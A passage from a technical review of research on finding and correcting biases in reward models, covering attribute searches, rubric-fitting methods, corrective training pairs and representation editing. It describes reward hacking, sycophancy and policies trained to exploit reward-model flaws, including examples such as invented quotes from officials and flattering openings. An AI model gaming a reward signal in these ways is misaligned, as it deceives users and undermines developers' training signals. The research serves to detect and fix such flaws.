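1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several scored answers to a prompt and suggests attributes that might explain the scores. The program keeps 64 suggestions that differ in meaning.
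2. **Rewrite.** A language model edits answers to add each attribute.
3. **Score.** The program computes $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ on 16 prompts in the first round and 32 in later ones.
4. **Select.** It drops many of the attributes that the reward model disfavours or the judge likes. It then keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of attributes that no other attribute beats on both measures.
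5. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the loop returns to step 2.

Wang and colleagues didn't mention reward models or bias in the proposing model's instructions, because they didn't want it to list biases it had read about. They also reversed the scores so that the model looked for features of apparently bad answers, which steers it towards features that people might dislike.

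The search tests 320 attributes per topic over five rounds, and some will look like biases by chance. It therefore ends with a stricter test of the last ten, using new prompts and three rewriting models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). Both conditions must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for the ten attributes, which means each uncorrected p-value must be below 0.005. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and attributes they thought people wouldn't mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

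A final test used a third set of prompts that had not been used in the search. For each condition, the researchers took the second-smallest of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it, multiplied it by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01. At least two rewriters therefore needed p-values below about 0.0003. Ten candidates passed.

### What the search found

The table shows five of the ten confirmed biases, with the lowest and highest values from the three rewriters.

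| Topic | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Political opinions | Puts triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| The model's own consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
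| Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 |

One user in the first topic asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly let console and PC players play together. In the original answer, the assistant said it couldn't verify this. The rewritten answer added an invented denial from the game's developer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the preference for quotations was a special case of a broader one. They wrote a new attribute by hand, asking for specific, subtly false details about the event, and measured a bias strength of 2.52. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this predicts that 93% of people would prefer the version with invented details, but the judge preferred it only 15.6% of the time. The search had found a real preference but described it too narrowly, so a developer who penalised only unsourced quotations would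 have left most of it in place.

The triple spaces began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers. The table follows the attribute through the search.

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Words typed twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

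The reward model penalized the first two attributes, so they weren't biases. They presumably survived because the judge rated them so low that few other attributes beat them on both measures. A search that kept only attributes with positive bias strength would have dropped them before reaching the spaces.

Searching each topic separately also helped. Triple spaces raised the reward in 13 of the 20 topics, most for conspiracy theories (by 2.37), and lowered it in the other seven, most for workplace emails (by 3.68). The average over all the topics is only 0.07, so a search on a mixture of them would probably have missed the bias. Similarly, the reward model strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not on a broad mixture of prompts.

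### How far to trust the pairs

The results depend on rewriters that change one thing at a time. GPT-5 mini graded most of the edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for this, but it had written a third of them itself. One attribute, long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, raised the reward by 6.37 when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but by 0.99 with Grok and 0.27 with Haiku. GPT-5 mini had probably changed something else too, and the attribute failed the final test.

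Two of the ten confirmed biases are less well supported than the others. For advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory, and for the mistakes that get people caught, only GPT-5 mini's edits met both conditions, since the reward model didn't clearly favour Grok's versions and the judge didn't disfavour Haiku's. Both attributes passed because the final test checked the two conditions separately, so a different pair of rewriters could satisfy each condition.

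Length could also explain several of these results if the reward model simply prefers longer refusals, since most of the confirmed attributes add a phrase or a sentence. For example, one original answer to a conspiracy theorist was "I can't help with that," and adding the advice about a mental health professional more than tripled its length. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test for this.

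A policy would not necessarily learn these habits. None of the sampled answers on the political topic had triple spaces, so a policy would rarely encounter them in training. Unsourced quotations appeared in 1.6% of answers about made-up events. If answers with such quotations score 1.2 points higher and nothing else differs, the exact solution for policy training raises their share to about 5% with a penalty weight of 1 and 15% with a weight of 0.5.

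### Flat search and planted biases

Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes per topic. One ran five rounds with four variations per survivor, another ran three rounds with eight, and the simplest proposed all the attributes in a single round and kept the best. They scored each search by adding up the bias strengths of the attributes it found, with a discount for any that resembled a stronger one. For example, two attributes with strengths of 2 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8 score $2 + 1.5\times(1-0.8) = 2.3$.

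The deepest search did best and the flat one worst. But each version ran only once, and only six topics produced any confirmed attributes, so the ranking could change with more runs.

To find out what the search misses, the researchers planted three known biases in a reward model, favoring responses that open with a word like "Sure", responses with section headers, and responses with lists. They used one reward model in both roles, adding a bonus for the attribute when it acted as the reward model and subtracting the same amount when it acted as the judge. They also added random noise to both scores. The proposing model usually suggested the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

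That result is less reassuring than it looks, because if the scores barely reflect the attribute, the proposing model must be listing features any language model would notice, such as section headers. The suggestions were most reliable when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the attribute, and less reliable when nearly all or almost none did. A rare habit such as mentioning goblins would therefore be hard to find this way unless a later variation happened on it. The test also covered only the first step of the search, with ten trials per setting.

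### A rubric that imitates the reward model

Where Wang's search lists separate faults, ARGO tries to describe everything the reward model values. It looks for the rubric under which an LLM judge's predictions come closest to the reward model's:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\mathrm{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

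For each pair, the divergence compares two probabilities that the first response wins. If the reward model gives 0.8, the divergence is 0.09 when the judge gives 0.6 and 0.83 when the judge gives 0.2. In a near tie, where one gives 0.52 and the other 0.48, it is only 0.003, although the two models prefer different responses. ARGO therefore concentrates on pairs where the reward model has a strong preference, whereas an accuracy score would count these pairs the same as near ties.

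The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed. A second language model learns to write rubrics by reinforcement learning, in four repeated steps:

1. It writes a batch of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. Training makes the writing model more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
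4. The program rewrites the writing model's prompt using what worked and what failed in earlier attempts.

Rubrics for one group of raters became simpler as training went on. Early versions had elaborate rules, such as capping the total score if an answer cited an invented source, and the judge often misapplied them. Later versions dropped most of these rules and agreed better with the reward model on new pairs. A rubric's final form therefore depends on both how the reward model works and what the judge can apply.

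### Ordinary users and experts

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The table compares excerpts from high-scoring rubrics.

| | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Main criterion | Addresses the request directly | Delivers exactly the requested answer, with few extras |
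| Accuracy | Fourth, below usable content such as code or lists | Second |
| Uncertainty | Penalises caution and refusing to guess | Prefers a targeted question to a guess, and a short refusal to an invented answer |
| User's premise | Accepts it and confirms it confidently | Penalises excessive validation |
| Unrequested suggestions | Rewards relevant ones | Penalises tips that overshadow the request |

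The ordinary users' rubric rewards concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" are present, and it rewards accepting the user's premise. Sodhi and colleagues point out that training heavily on such a signal could lead to the kind of flattery seen in GPT-4o. The two groups also judged different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the contrast between them.

In another test, ARGO described a reward model trained on people's judgements of how web pages look. The rubric ranked layout and typography above working controls. In one example, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because it looked better.

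On the ordinary users' data, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices. They don't specify what the 64% was measured against, but elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs. If they used the same measure here, the first group of rubrics was trained on the same target used in the test, so the comparison is weak evidence of which group describes the users better.

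### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used neither proposing models nor judges. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. A person can then read the highest-scoring (optimal) and lowest-scoring (pessimal) tokens. Two reward models from the same developer differed sharply. The one built on Gemma put forms of "love" at the top, and the one built on Llama put "freedom" first. Both gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups, probably because such words occur mostly in rejected examples in safety data. Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of people,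 things and ideas with those made by visitors to a website. Kendall's tau between the two averaged 0.29, and the models put "Black people" thousands of places lower than the visitors did.

Some of these preferences don't come from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on different base models with the same comparisons and settings. Those built on Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. The base models showed the same split before any preference training, so the comparisons don't explain it.

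A complete list of one-token answers includes every token, whereas Wang's search can miss an attribute. But chat assistants aren't trained to give one-word answers, and the number of possible responses grows too fast with length for the method to cover longer ones. For those, the researchers used an optimisation method that swaps tokens to raise the score. It produced high-scoring strings that were mostly ungrammatical, which reveal flaws in the reward model but are hard to summarise as a preference.

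### Predicting scores and explaining them

A rubric can predict a reward model's choices without describing what causes them. Suppose a reward model favours long answers regardless of tone, and the confident answers in the test data are longer. A rubric that rewards a confident tone would agree with the reward model on most pairs, and a developer who read it would try to correct a bias towards confidence instead of one towards length. Scoring confident and hesitant versions of the same answer, matched for length, would expose the error. Wang's search makes this kind of edit for every attribute, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests its explanations with edits in both directions. Sodhi and colleagues report no such test for ARGO.

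*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. By that standard, ARGO's 76% on held-out pairs is some evidence of faithfulness, but how strong it is depends on which inputs count as related. The held-out pairs presumably resembled those used to write the rubric, while a policy in training moves towards responses that neither set contains.

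A more demanding check is to train a policy on the description itself. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) did this in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* with Obj-Disco, a method that approximates a reward signal as a weighted sum of objectives written in words. Policies trained on the description earned over 90% as much of the original reward as policies trained directly on the reward model. The researchers then showed people an answer from the original policy and asked which of four other answers showed the most similar behavior. People chose the Obj-Disco policy's answer 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method and 25% expected from guessing.

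So the description reproduced the scores far better than the behaviour. The 90% may also overstate how well it reproduced the scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a reward model's preferences, but it does change the ratio of two scores. If one policy averages 1 and the other 2, the ratio is 50%, but adding 10 to every score makes it 92%. Comparing how much each policy improved on the starting model would avoid this problem.

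### Preferences outside the description

A rubric with 76% agreement leaves about a quarter of the pairs unexplained. Many of these may be near ties, where a mismatch matters little, but others could involve a rare feature with a strong effect on the reward. If the feature appears in 1 pair in 100, omitting it from the rubric lowers agreement by at most 1 point, which is easy to miss among the other 23 points of disagreement. But training can make such a feature much more common, so the unexplained part may matter more after training.

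Some of what a reward model learns may be hard to write as a rubric that a judge could apply. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that reward models pick up shortcuts specific to their dataset, such as which language model wrote a response.

Obj-Disco builds its description of a reward one objective at a time. After adding each objective, it picks the prompts on which the description fits the reward worst, shows a language model how the policy's answers to them changed during training, and asks for another objective. Chen and colleagues tested this on a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. The method found an undesirable objective, such as growing more permissive about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 runs and missed the problem in the rest. Asking a language model for all the objectives at once never found an undesirable one. A fixed list of 15 objectives that the researchers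 had written in advance did so in 44.1% of runs, which makes a good checklist a strong alternative.

### When the judge shares the bias

LLM judges usually agree with people on some tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which strong judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge checked whether responses broke specific rules and agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

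Other tasks are harder. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement on design advice with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Human experts scored 0.72 with one another, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 against the human majority. High agreement can also mislead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that if people's recorded choices don't express their real preferences, a judge that matches those choices has the same flaw.

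LLM judges and reward models may well share a length bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with only 0.44 for people's ratings. The paper also found another bias that the judges share, which averaging several judges' ratings doesn't remove.

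Wang's definition excludes any bias that the judge shares strongly enough. Suppose people would choose the version with some attribute only 20% of the time, but the judge is biased towards the attribute by enough to multiply those odds by 4.5. The judge would then choose that version 53% of the time, so the search would drop the attribute, however much the reward model overrates it. The judge can also be more lenient towards familiar writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites earlier research which found that judges favour their own output. For seven of the ten confirmed biases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most lenient towards the versions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had edited. Haiku may just write better edits, but it is impossible to tell because the judge and the rewriter come from the same developer.

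ARGO hides a shared bias differently, because its rubric can omit the bias and agreement will still be high. If the judge and the reward model both favour long answers, the judge will pick them whether or not the rubric mentions length, and a developer reading the rubric has no reason to suspect the preference. Running the judge with an empty rubric would show how much of the agreement comes from the judge's own preferences, but Sodhi and colleagues don't report this baseline.

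Human raters could check these audits fairly quickly. Wang and colleagues read the candidates themselves but didn't run a study with raters. Rating 50 pairs for each of the 17 candidates would take 850 judgements, or about 14 hours at a minute each, and would estimate each win rate to within about 14 percentage points. That would catch attributes the judge wrongly marked as undesirable. To catch biases that the judge shares with the reward model, raters would have to look at the attributes the search discarded, starting with those that raised the reward most and that the judge preferred.

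## Three open reward models: turning discovered biases into corrective examples

Many ordinary comparisons can't correct a reward model's bias, because the feature it wrongly favors is in both responses or in neither. A developer can instead build pairs that contradict the bias. The developer adds the feature to the response people rejected, leaves the preferred response unchanged, and trains the model to keep choosing the preferred one. *RewardExplainer* tested this on three open reward models. All three then did better on two tests of bias, though training on ordinary comparisons alone produced 60% to 71% of the gain on the main test.

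### How a corrective pair works

Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. People preferred "About a week" to "About three weeks", and the reward model scores them 2 and 0.5. But it also adds 2 points to any response that opens with a compliment. A language model rewrites the wrong answer as "What a thoughtful question! About three weeks", which scores 2.5, more than the correct answer. The corrective example pairs this rewrite with "About a week", which is labeled as the better response.

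The developer can assign this label without asking anyone, because a compliment is not a good reason to prefer a wrong answer. However, any mistake in the old label carries over to the new one.

Let $b$ be the bonus for the compliment. The original pair gives no information about $b$, but the score gap in the corrective pair is $1.5 - b$. With $b = 2$, the logistic loss is 0.97 on the corrective pair and 0.20 on the original pair, and the easiest way to reduce the loss on the corrective pair is to lower $b$.

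The slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is $\sigma(b - 1.5)$, which falls from 0.62 at $b = 2$ to 0.18 at $b = 0$ but never reaches zero. Corrective pairs therefore keep lowering $b$ after the bias is gone. A reward model trained on too many of them could start giving good responses lower scores for having a friendly opening.

### Five biases named in advance

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five biases chosen in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers first measured how far the preferences of four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, differed from people's. For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote 100 responses to have more of the feature, then rewrote the results to have less of it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so both versions carried GPT-4o's style. Three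 people judged each pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the biases, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

On average, the reward models contradicted the majority in 39.4% of pairs. Some of their preferences could have come from the training data, in which people chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of two responses was a list.

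To correct a bias, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias, with 250 ordinary pairs mixed in for lists and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Bias | Preferring the version with more of it | Contradicting people | 95% range for contradicting people |
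|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average rate of contradiction fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and nearly all of the drop came from vagueness and jargon. The two increases are within the margin of error, but they are consistent with overcorrection. Before the correction, the reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often, so the corrective pairs could only lower those preferences further.

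Whether the sycophancy result is bad depends on the standard used to judge it. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a reward model as wrong if it disagrees with what crowdworkers liked when they read the responses, and ChatGPT's users also seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

For length, the reward models' preference for long responses became much weaker, but their agreement with people did not increase much. A reward model can prefer the longer response as often as people do without preferring it in the same pairs. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, and a reward model that preferred it in a random 33.7% of pairs would still contradict them in about 45% of pairs.

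One round of training can combine corrections for several biases. After training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the preference for longer versions fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% measured in people. Average scores on the first RewardBench fell by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't use any corrected model to train a policy, and they call RewardBench a coarse measure of how useful a reward model is in practice.

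### Teaching indifference with ties

A different kind of pair avoids overcorrection. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take two responses and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither now answers the question, so they label the pair a tie. If $d$ is the score gap, the loss for a tie is:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

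This loss is smallest when $d = 0$, so if one response is longer or has more headings, the loss pulls the bonus for those features towards zero and no further.

The ties also make a list of biases unnecessary, since any difference between the two responses counts as irrelevant. The researchers combine the ties with examples that teach what does matter. To make these, a language model lists the qualities that count for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of them. The method beat standard training on RewardBench by up to 5.4% on average and by up to 13.2% on safety. The researchers tested it with best-of-N selection and did not train a policy. The method also assumes that a reward model that ignores length among useless answers will ignore it among useful ones too.

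### Testing an explanation in both directions

Nobody would have put triple spaces or goblins on a list of five biases. *RewardExplainer* describes a way to get the list from the reward model's own scores. A small language model, the explainer, reads two scored responses and proposes what the reward model liked about the winner. Its training has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them. Each explanation names one behaviour, such as answering the question before giving background.
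2. The explainer writes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. For each explanation, GPT-5.4 mini adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
4. The explainer trains with DPO to write explanations like those that passed.

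Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour guards against artefacts of editing. If the reward model just gave higher scores to text edited by GPT-5.4 mini, both edits would raise the score and the explanation would fail the test. The method guards less well against length bias, because adding a behaviour usually lengthens the text and removing it shortens it. GPT-5.4 mini is instructed to keep the length about the same, but in one published example it removed the behaviour by deleting a closing sentence.

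Edits can also change a response's quality. In another example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that start with a direct answer. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The new sentence is direct, but it also clarifies a response that had suggested cattle have wings, so the reward model may have been rewarding accuracy.

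The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. For FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, 48.44% of the explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35.57% of GPT-4o's and 21.05% of those from an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass, so the explainer did much better than chance but was still wrong about half the time. For the other two reward models, the best explainer for each beat GPT-4o by a smaller margin, about 6 and 7 percentage points.

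### From explanations to corrective pairs

To find biases, the researchers ran the explainer on 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed in both directions and the reward model had contradicted the human label on that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged the survivors into a short list. For RM-Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, it had six entries:

- padding that repeats the same content
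- polished, expert-sounding wording
- repeating the user's own details back
- mentioning extra uses or topics
- more forceful wording, such as "should" for "can"
- precise statements of uncertainty

The list is based on very few examples. If RM-Mistral contradicted a quarter of the labels, all six entries came from about a dozen pairs, and some of those labels may have been wrong.

The method also had hints about what biases to look for. The published instructions for writing explanations name unnecessary length, redundancy, "prestige language", confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and the first, second and fifth entries closely match some of these. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs came from datasets of known reward hacks, one of which Bharadwaj and colleagues had built. Wang and colleagues had kept such hints out of their search.

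The last entry is risky to train against because an invented confidence figure makes a response worse, while a genuine one makes it better. Every corrective pair puts the feature only in the rejected response, so the reward model can't learn the difference from these pairs.

For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response in 500 ordinary training pairs to add the biased feature. A second GPT-4o call checked that the rejected response now had the feature, that the preferred response lacked it, and that the preferred response was still better. After this check and a length limit, 811 pairs remained for FsfairX, 775 for RM-Mistral and 528 for a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters. RM-Mistral had six biases and therefore 3,000 candidate pairs, of which about a quarter remained. The researchers then fine-tuned each reward model on its corrective pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary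 comparisons.

### What the corrections gained

The main test in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) was the paper's own benchmark, RewardHackBench, which measures whether reward models prefer a sound response to one with a disguised flaw. For the legal and policy part, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound responses. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each response to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping the length almost the same. Law students reviewed the results. The rest of the benchmark comes from an existing set of tricky chat questions. The test portion of the benchmark has 967 pairs.

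The second test, JudgeBiasBench, comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and adds known biases to responses under controlled conditions. JudgeBench measures general ability to pick the better response. The table gives scores out of 100, and "ordinary" means fine-tuning on the same total amount of data without corrective pairs.

| Reward model | Fine-tuning | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
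|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.22 | 62.59 | 58.57 |
| | Ordinary | 74.77 | 65.13 | 59.43 |
| | Corrective | 77.84 | 70.41 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.22 | 69.04 | 63.51 |
| | Ordinary | 76.22 | 70.10 | 61.60 |
| | Corrective | 78.70 | 74.54 | 62.18 |
| Skywork | None | 76.94 | 75.77 | 70.69 |
| | Ordinary | 77.56 | 76.36 | 71.47 |
| | Corrective | 77.97 | 76.64 | 70.29 |

The fair comparison is between corrective and ordinary fine-tuning. On RewardHackBench, corrective fine-tuning scored about 3 points higher for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork, or about 30, 24 and 4 of the 967 test pairs. The first two gains are probably real, although the paper gives no error ranges, and the Skywork gain is indistinguishable from no effect. The benefit was clearer on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, at more than 4 points each.

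Two of the three models ended slightly lower on JudgeBench than they began. Skywork lost 0.4 points and RM-Mistral lost 1.3. RM-Mistral lost even more with ordinary fine-tuning, so the corrective pairs weren't the cause.

On the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench, where the flawed response agrees too readily or drops a needed caveat, fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered all three models' scores by between 2 and 5 points, a drop the averages don't show. The corrective pairs more than made up the loss for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but Skywork still ended 2.4 points below where it started.

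The researchers didn't train a policy on any of the three corrected models. Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary pairs and benchmark examples, as a baseline to compare with directly editing a reward model's output layer.

### Using the reward model to find its own mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's scores to steer a policy, word by word, towards responses that the reward model misjudges. REFORM does not use explanations.

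To produce bad responses with high scores, they train a policy on comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write what people rejected. At each step the program takes the five tokens that this policy $\pi_-$ finds most likely and picks the one that maximises:

$$r(x, y_{<i}\,t) + \alpha \log \pi_-(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $t$ is the candidate token and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. The first term favors a high reward and the second keeps the text readable. To find good responses with low scores, the program instead favors a low reward and uses a policy trained on the normal labels.

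Pathmanathan and Huang do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fits best, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence it most. They keep a bad variant if it outscores the preferred response, and a good variant if it scores below the rejected one. They turn each kept variant into a new pair with the correct label, then retrain the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

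They report that this enlarged Anthropic's comparisons from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs and a second safety dataset, PKU BeaverTails, from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are 10%, the amount expected if every selected pair produced two variants and the filter removed none. The search doesn't always succeed, so the reported totals may be upper limits.

To test robustness, the researchers had a language model pad responses, repeat or misspell harmful words, or put them in capitals, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy fell. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) reported an average improvement of 35% to 45% in the later conference version. REFORM did slightly worse on capitals. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, those losses amount to 3 and 9 pairs.

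Retraining from scratch mattered, because fine-tuning the finished reward model on only the new pairs reduced its accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. A developer with a few hundred corrective pairs should therefore mix them with ordinary pairs.

The method finds mistakes but not their causes, and some of its examples are odd. In one, the steered policy refused a user's request for help with a cyberattack in text full of misspellings and stray capitals. The reward model scored this refusal −1.21 and a fluent harmful response 2.08. Ranking the refusal higher is right for safety, but the pair may also teach the reward model to tolerate garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a policy won't learn to write that way as long as training keeps it close to its starting point.

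### Who checked the pairs

Language models wrote all the new responses in these three projects. People supplied the original comparisons and, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also judged the test pairs. But none of the papers reports that anyone read the corrective pairs before training. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether their variants were still good or bad as intended, and suggest human labelling as a later step.

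A language model used to filter training pairs can remove the most useful ones if it shares the reward model's bias. In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-4o discards a pair if it judges the rewritten response to be the better one. If GPT-4o favors padding, it will discard the pairs in which padding was most persuasive, and the reward model will train on the easy cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence of this risk for sycophancy. As judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

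Reading all 775 of RM-Mistral's corrective pairs would take a person about 13 hours at a minute each. A sample of 100 would be enough to notice if, say, a tenth of the labels were wrong.

### Policies trained on corrected reward models

REFORM is the only one of the three methods whose researchers used the corrected model for training. They compared it with the original reward model in best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO, mostly on BeaverTails. Gemini rated responses from the policies that used the corrected model as slightly less harmful, and readability was similar. However, the PPO runs stopped early, so they don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit weaknesses in the corrected model during longer training.

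Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested that more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading open reward models, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs with such responses as the rejected half, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the policy stopped finding such responses. Policies trained with the resulting reward model could then run for three times as many steps as with a conventional one before reward hacking appeared.

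Like other searches that rely on disagreement, this one misses mistakes that both models make. The results suggest that disagreement is more informative on responses from the adversarial policy, where the gaps between the two models' scores were much larger. On those responses, the gap's correlation with the gold reward was −0.70, compared with −0.05 on ordinary responses.

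## Five open reward models: removing a bias from the internal representation

Correcting a reward model with corrective pairs requires further training on hundreds of new examples. If the model's weights are public, a developer can instead look for the bias in the internal representation the model uses to compute its score, and subtract it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, called mechanistic reward shaping, to five open reward models. The method nearly removed a penalty on hedged answers and reduced length biases, but it couldn't remove sycophancy without also removing useful agreement with the user.

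### A bias as a direction

A reward model built on a language model turns a prompt and response into lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The list for the last token after the last layer is the hidden state $h$, with 4,096 entries in a typical 8-billion-parameter model. The output layer, or head, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w\cdot h(x,y) + b$$

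Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A response affects the score only through $h$. The method assumes that a feature such as length corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so that making a response longer moves its hidden state in roughly the same direction whatever the response is about.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (3, 4), and the score uses weights (2, 1) and no constant. The score is $3\times2 + 4\times1 = 10$. If the first entry records only length, the bias lies along the direction (1, 0). Setting that entry to zero gives the state (0, 4) and a score of 4. A shorter response with the state (1, 4) scored 6 before this change and also scores 4 after it, so the two responses tie.

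In a real model the direction cuts across many entries. If $p$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then $p\cdot h$ measures how far the state extends along it, and the edit subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the edit removes the whole component, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it removes half.

Fein and colleagues find $p$ by averaging the hidden states of two groups of responses that differ in the feature, then subtracting one average from the other. For hedging, answers in one group began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other group gave the same answers directly. Anything else that differs between the groups on average also ends up in $p$, so the pairs need to be matched as carefully as counterfactual pairs. A program can write these pairs from a template, without anyone judging which answer is better. Most of the directions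 came from about 500 questions per dataset.

### Length, hedging and answer order

The five models were three from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one from OpenAssistant. To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer of about 184 words to a school maths problem with a correct one that was either short (171 words) or padded (477 words). The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

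| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | After | Long correct answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
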